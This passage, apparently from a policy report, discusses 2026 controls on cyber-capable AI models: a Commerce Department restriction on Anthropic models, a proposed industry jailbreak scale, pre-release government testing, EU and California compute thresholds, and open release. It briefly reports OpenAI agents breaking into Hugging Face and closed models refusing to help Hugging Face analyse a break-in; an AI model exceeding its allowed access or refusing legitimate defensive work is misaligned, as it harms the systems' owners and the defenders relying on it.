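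Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction, and whether the department had followed the interagency process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

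On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later, Commerce sent a letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), but it kept the restriction on Fable. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after an interruption that Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put at 18 days. The lawsuit was only a week old by then, so the main legal question was still open.

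Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which makes the model less useful to some users. The company has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. If the companies had already agreed on a scale, the problem might have been resolved with a phone call and a fix, without a worldwide shutdown.

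### Testing before release

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their strongest models for government review 30 days before a full public release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. If the review finds that a model's cyber abilities could endanger critical infrastructure, the developer and the government together choose trusted partners to get it first. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency runs the benchmarks and keeps them classified. Secrecy stops developers from training on the tests, but it may also keep a company from knowing why its model failed.

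The executive order expressly disclaims any power to require licences for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains. Commerce then imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law, which made it hard for developers to treat the voluntary process as purely voluntary. On 26 June another AI company released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave the government the list of partners. The company called this a short-term step.

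The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and AISI in Britain, both government institutes, do much of the technical testing by agreement with developers. US officials and AISI tested Fable's safeguards before its launch, and CAISI later tested the old and new versions. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its assessment makes it harder to understand why another part of the department had the model withdrawn, though the department may have had intelligence that it could not share.

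Such tests can find problems that a developer has missed, as AISI's did with GPT-6 Astra. But an institute that depends on the developer's cooperation can only report them. Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. These promises would be more useful if they also bound its competitors, which Anthropic wants.

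### Duties in law

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice spells out these duties and lists cyber attacks among the risks to assess. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that American companies have signed it. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses.

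California's law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new frontier models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state cannot use the law to stop a release. The law concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same thresholds.

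Small specialists largely escape both laws, because the laws rely on training compute. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's limit is 10²⁶. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. For Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, with 5 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²³

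This is about a thirtieth of the European limit and a three-hundredth of the Californian one. The true figure is higher, because Microsoft used somewhat more text and the estimate leaves out the repeated attempts of reinforcement learning, but it would have to be about 30 times the estimate to reach even the European limit. The Commission can still designate a model below that limit if the model's abilities justify it. California's definition also leaves out harm spread across many small incidents. If a cheap scanner helped 10,000 criminals do $200,000 of damage each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the damage limit.

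OpenAI proposed broader duties in October 2026, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to make developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users secure the systems they control. Including hosts is important for security models because the duty would then reach a company that rents out somebody else's open-weight model, though it would do little about a criminal who runs one at home. The blueprint also calls for governments to get advanced AI to defenders and to deal with older problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which are why many organisations take so long to install a patch.

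### Companies, governments or open release

Companies can act faster and more precisely than governments. OpenAI tightened its precautions for Astra within days of seeing worrying results, before it had proof. A company can also close one customer's account, whereas the June order shut out everyone. Companies disagree about how widely to grant access, which gives some room to learn what works. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's tight restrictions in April with OpenAI's plan for wider access. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reported that OpenAI argued then for giving many trusted defenders access under strict controls instead of picking a small group.

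A company that chooses which defenders get access is also deciding which hospitals and countries are protected first, and those left out cannot vote on the decision or appeal it. The company also has commercial reasons to favour large customers. A government can answer to the public for such choices, has intelligence that companies lack, and can apply one rule to every developer, so that careful companies do not lose business to careless ones.

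The leading developers largely accept this. OpenAI wants "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", and Anthropic said on the day of the order against it that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. They differ on how much power governments should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not block a release. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse one, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The institute also warns that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs does not exist yet, including defined thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments.

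The June order supports both sides of this argument. It showed that a government can stop a release within hours, which no voluntary scheme guarantees. It also showed the damage officials can do when they have that power without published criteria, a technical standard or an appeal. A law that required written reasons and gave the developer a few days to repair a minor fault would probably have avoided most of the damage, while keeping an emergency power to stop a model being used to attack a power grid.

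Supporters of open release can point to Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in after closed models had refused. It did so without needing anyone's approval or sending its private records to anyone else. Users of such a model also can't lose it in the middle of an emergency because of a government order or a policy change, the way Mythos users did in June. Open release also resolves the dispute over fair access, since a maintainer in Nairobi gets the model on the same day as a bank in New York.

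The great disadvantage of open release is that nobody can undo a mistake. That is a strong reason not to release a model like Astra openly while hardened browsers and operating systems still have flaws that it can exploit. Releasing a cheap bug-finding model is much less risky if attackers can already download one nearly as good.

A developer could therefore restrict a small specialist model for a fixed period and then release it to everyone. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long the restriction could be useful. Vetted defenders would still get a head start, and everyone else would know when they would get access.
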